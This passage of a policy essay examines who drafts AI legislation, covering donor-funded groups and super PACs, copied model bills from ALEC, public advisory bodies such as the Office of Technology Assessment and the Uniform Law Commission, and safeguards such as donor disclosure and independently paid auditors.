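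Still, donors may gain access even if they don't change votes, as Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests. A company that only wants to stop a federal safety bill may need little more than access.

Public First shows why a body's formal status is a poor guide to its independence. Its parent, Public First Action, is a non-profit that belongs to neither a developer nor the government. It had raised more than $80m by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Half of that came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Sledge notes that Anthropic barred its donations from being spent on elections. But a restricted gift can still free up money for campaigns by paying for a group's other work.

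Each network includes a 501(c)(4) organisation, which doesn't have to name its donors, according to Citation Needed, a project that tracks political spending. The super PACs do have to report their donors and spending, but their money can still be hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30m through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog alleges this broke federal disclosure rules.

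### Copied bills and hidden authors

The origins of model legislation can be even harder to trace than those of election spending. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), founded in 1973, brings conservative state legislators, companies and campaign groups together on task forces that vote on model bills. Legislators then introduce the text in their own states, usually without mentioning ALEC. The public could not read most of these bills until 2011, when the Center for Media and Democracy, a watchdog group, published more than 800 leaked documents.

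In 2019, USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity used software to compare state bills with model texts from many organisations, including ALEC. They found at least 10,000 bills from the previous eight years that were almost entirely copies of these texts. More than 2,100 had become law. Some had misleading names. An "asbestos transparency" bill, for example, made it harder for people with asbestos diseases to win compensation.

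The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found in 2014 that legislators with little staff or experience were more likely to use ALEC's model bills. This fits Hall and Deardorff's subsidy theory. The same lack of staff or experience that makes these legislators need a ready-made bill also makes it harder for them to check it.

Copying a bill is not a problem in itself. Illinois copied most of SB 53, but California's committee reports had named that bill's outside sponsors, so Illinois legislators could find out who had promoted the text. Congress has no similar practice of naming outside sponsors. If Politico had not published Anthropic's draft, a member could have introduced it without telling colleagues where it came from.

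### Public alternatives

Legislatures can also pay for advice themselves. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, under a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. Its staff produced about 750 studies, which usually set out options and left the choice to members.

Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut the institution's own costs, and the Office of Technology Assessment, which spent about $20m a year, was easy to cut. Critics complained that its studies took too long, sometimes appearing after the relevant vote, and duplicated other agencies' work. Some Republicans also remembered its sceptical reports on Ronald Reagan's missile defence plan. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995 but never repealed the law that created it, so a future Congress could reopen it by funding it again. The Government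 Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has had a technology assessment team since 2019.

The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology started in 1989 with charitable donations. Parliament took over the funding in 1993 and made the office permanent in 2001. It is much smaller than the American office was, and it mainly produces four-page briefings, which outside experts review before publication. Doctoral students write many of these briefings during fellowships of about three months, supervised by permanent staff. Research councils and charities often fund the fellowships, so the office still relies partly on outside money. It makes no recommendations and does not draft bills, which helps it keep the trust of all parties but makes it less useful to someone who needs legal text.

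The Uniform Law Commission writes complete bills. American states founded it in 1892 and appoint its members, who are unpaid lawyers. The members publish their drafts, debate each one line by line at two or more annual meetings, and then vote by state. The commission helped write the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales and other business dealings across the country.

A publicly appointed body can still produce an unbalanced draft. In 1999 the commission approved a model law on software contracts that consumer groups, libraries and many state attorneys general thought too favourable to software companies. Only Virginia and Maryland adopted it, and the commission stopped promoting it in 2003. The open process gave opponents time to warn the states, though it did not prevent the mistake.

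The ratings below are rough judgements. Access covers both legislators and technical information.

| Type of body | Independence | Speed | Access | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Low | Days or weeks | Knows its own models and meets ministers easily | Lasts, but its aims change with its business |
| Donor-funded group | Free of government but not of its funders | Weeks | Has to earn legislators' trust and needs permission to test models | Survives elections but not the loss of donors |
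| ALEC | Low, because companies vote on drafts | Months | Legislators are members | Active since 1973 |
| Committee chosen by ministers | Moderate | One or two years | Reports directly to ministers | Usually ends with its report |
| Legislature's research office | High, apart from its budget | Months to two years | Serves members directly but can't compel companies | The British office has lasted, the American one closed |
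| Uniform Law Commission | High | Several years | Reaches every state but has no special access to AI models | Active since 1892 |

A legislator in a hurry will be tempted to use a company's draft, because companies write quickly and know the technology. The public bodies would be more useful in a crisis if they had already prepared AI bills.

### Safeguards

Some of the best measurements of how much funders influence research come from medicine. A 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues found that industry-funded studies of drugs and devices reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. AI policy groups should therefore at least publish the names of their large donors, the amounts and any conditions.

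Disclosing a conflict of interest may not be enough to correct for it. In a 2005 experiment, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. A congressional aide who reads that a company paid for a draft may also trust it too much.

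Publishing a draft bill lets rivals look for problems that a congressional aide would miss. Anthropic had been sharing its bill privately with congressional offices before the text leaked. Critics found the main weaknesses within days of the leak, and the company promised changes. A simple rule would require members of Congress to name anyone outside Congress who wrote a substantial part of a bill and to publish the text they received.

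The best evidence concerns who pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants that normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random half, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. Drafters could copy this arrangement for AI evaluators. A policy group could similarly pool its donations and let someone other than the donors choose who reviews its work.

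Evidence for a cross-party board is mixed. The British science office has one and has survived several changes of government, but an equal split between the parties did not prevent the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment. A board probably protects the content of reports better than it protects the budget. An endowment or a multi-year funding commitment would protect the budget better, but it would also keep funding a group that did poor work.

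A policy body gives up very little by publishing its members' dissents. In a 2006 experiment, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave three-person groups a hiring problem in which each member held different information. Groups whose members initially disagreed shared more of what they knew and chose the best candidate more often. The experiment did not test whether publishing the disagreement helps readers, but the Warnock Committee printed its members' dissents and Parliament still adopted its main proposal. If experts drafting an AI bill disagree about a figure, such as a computing threshold, their group could also print the alternative some of them preferred and their reasons.
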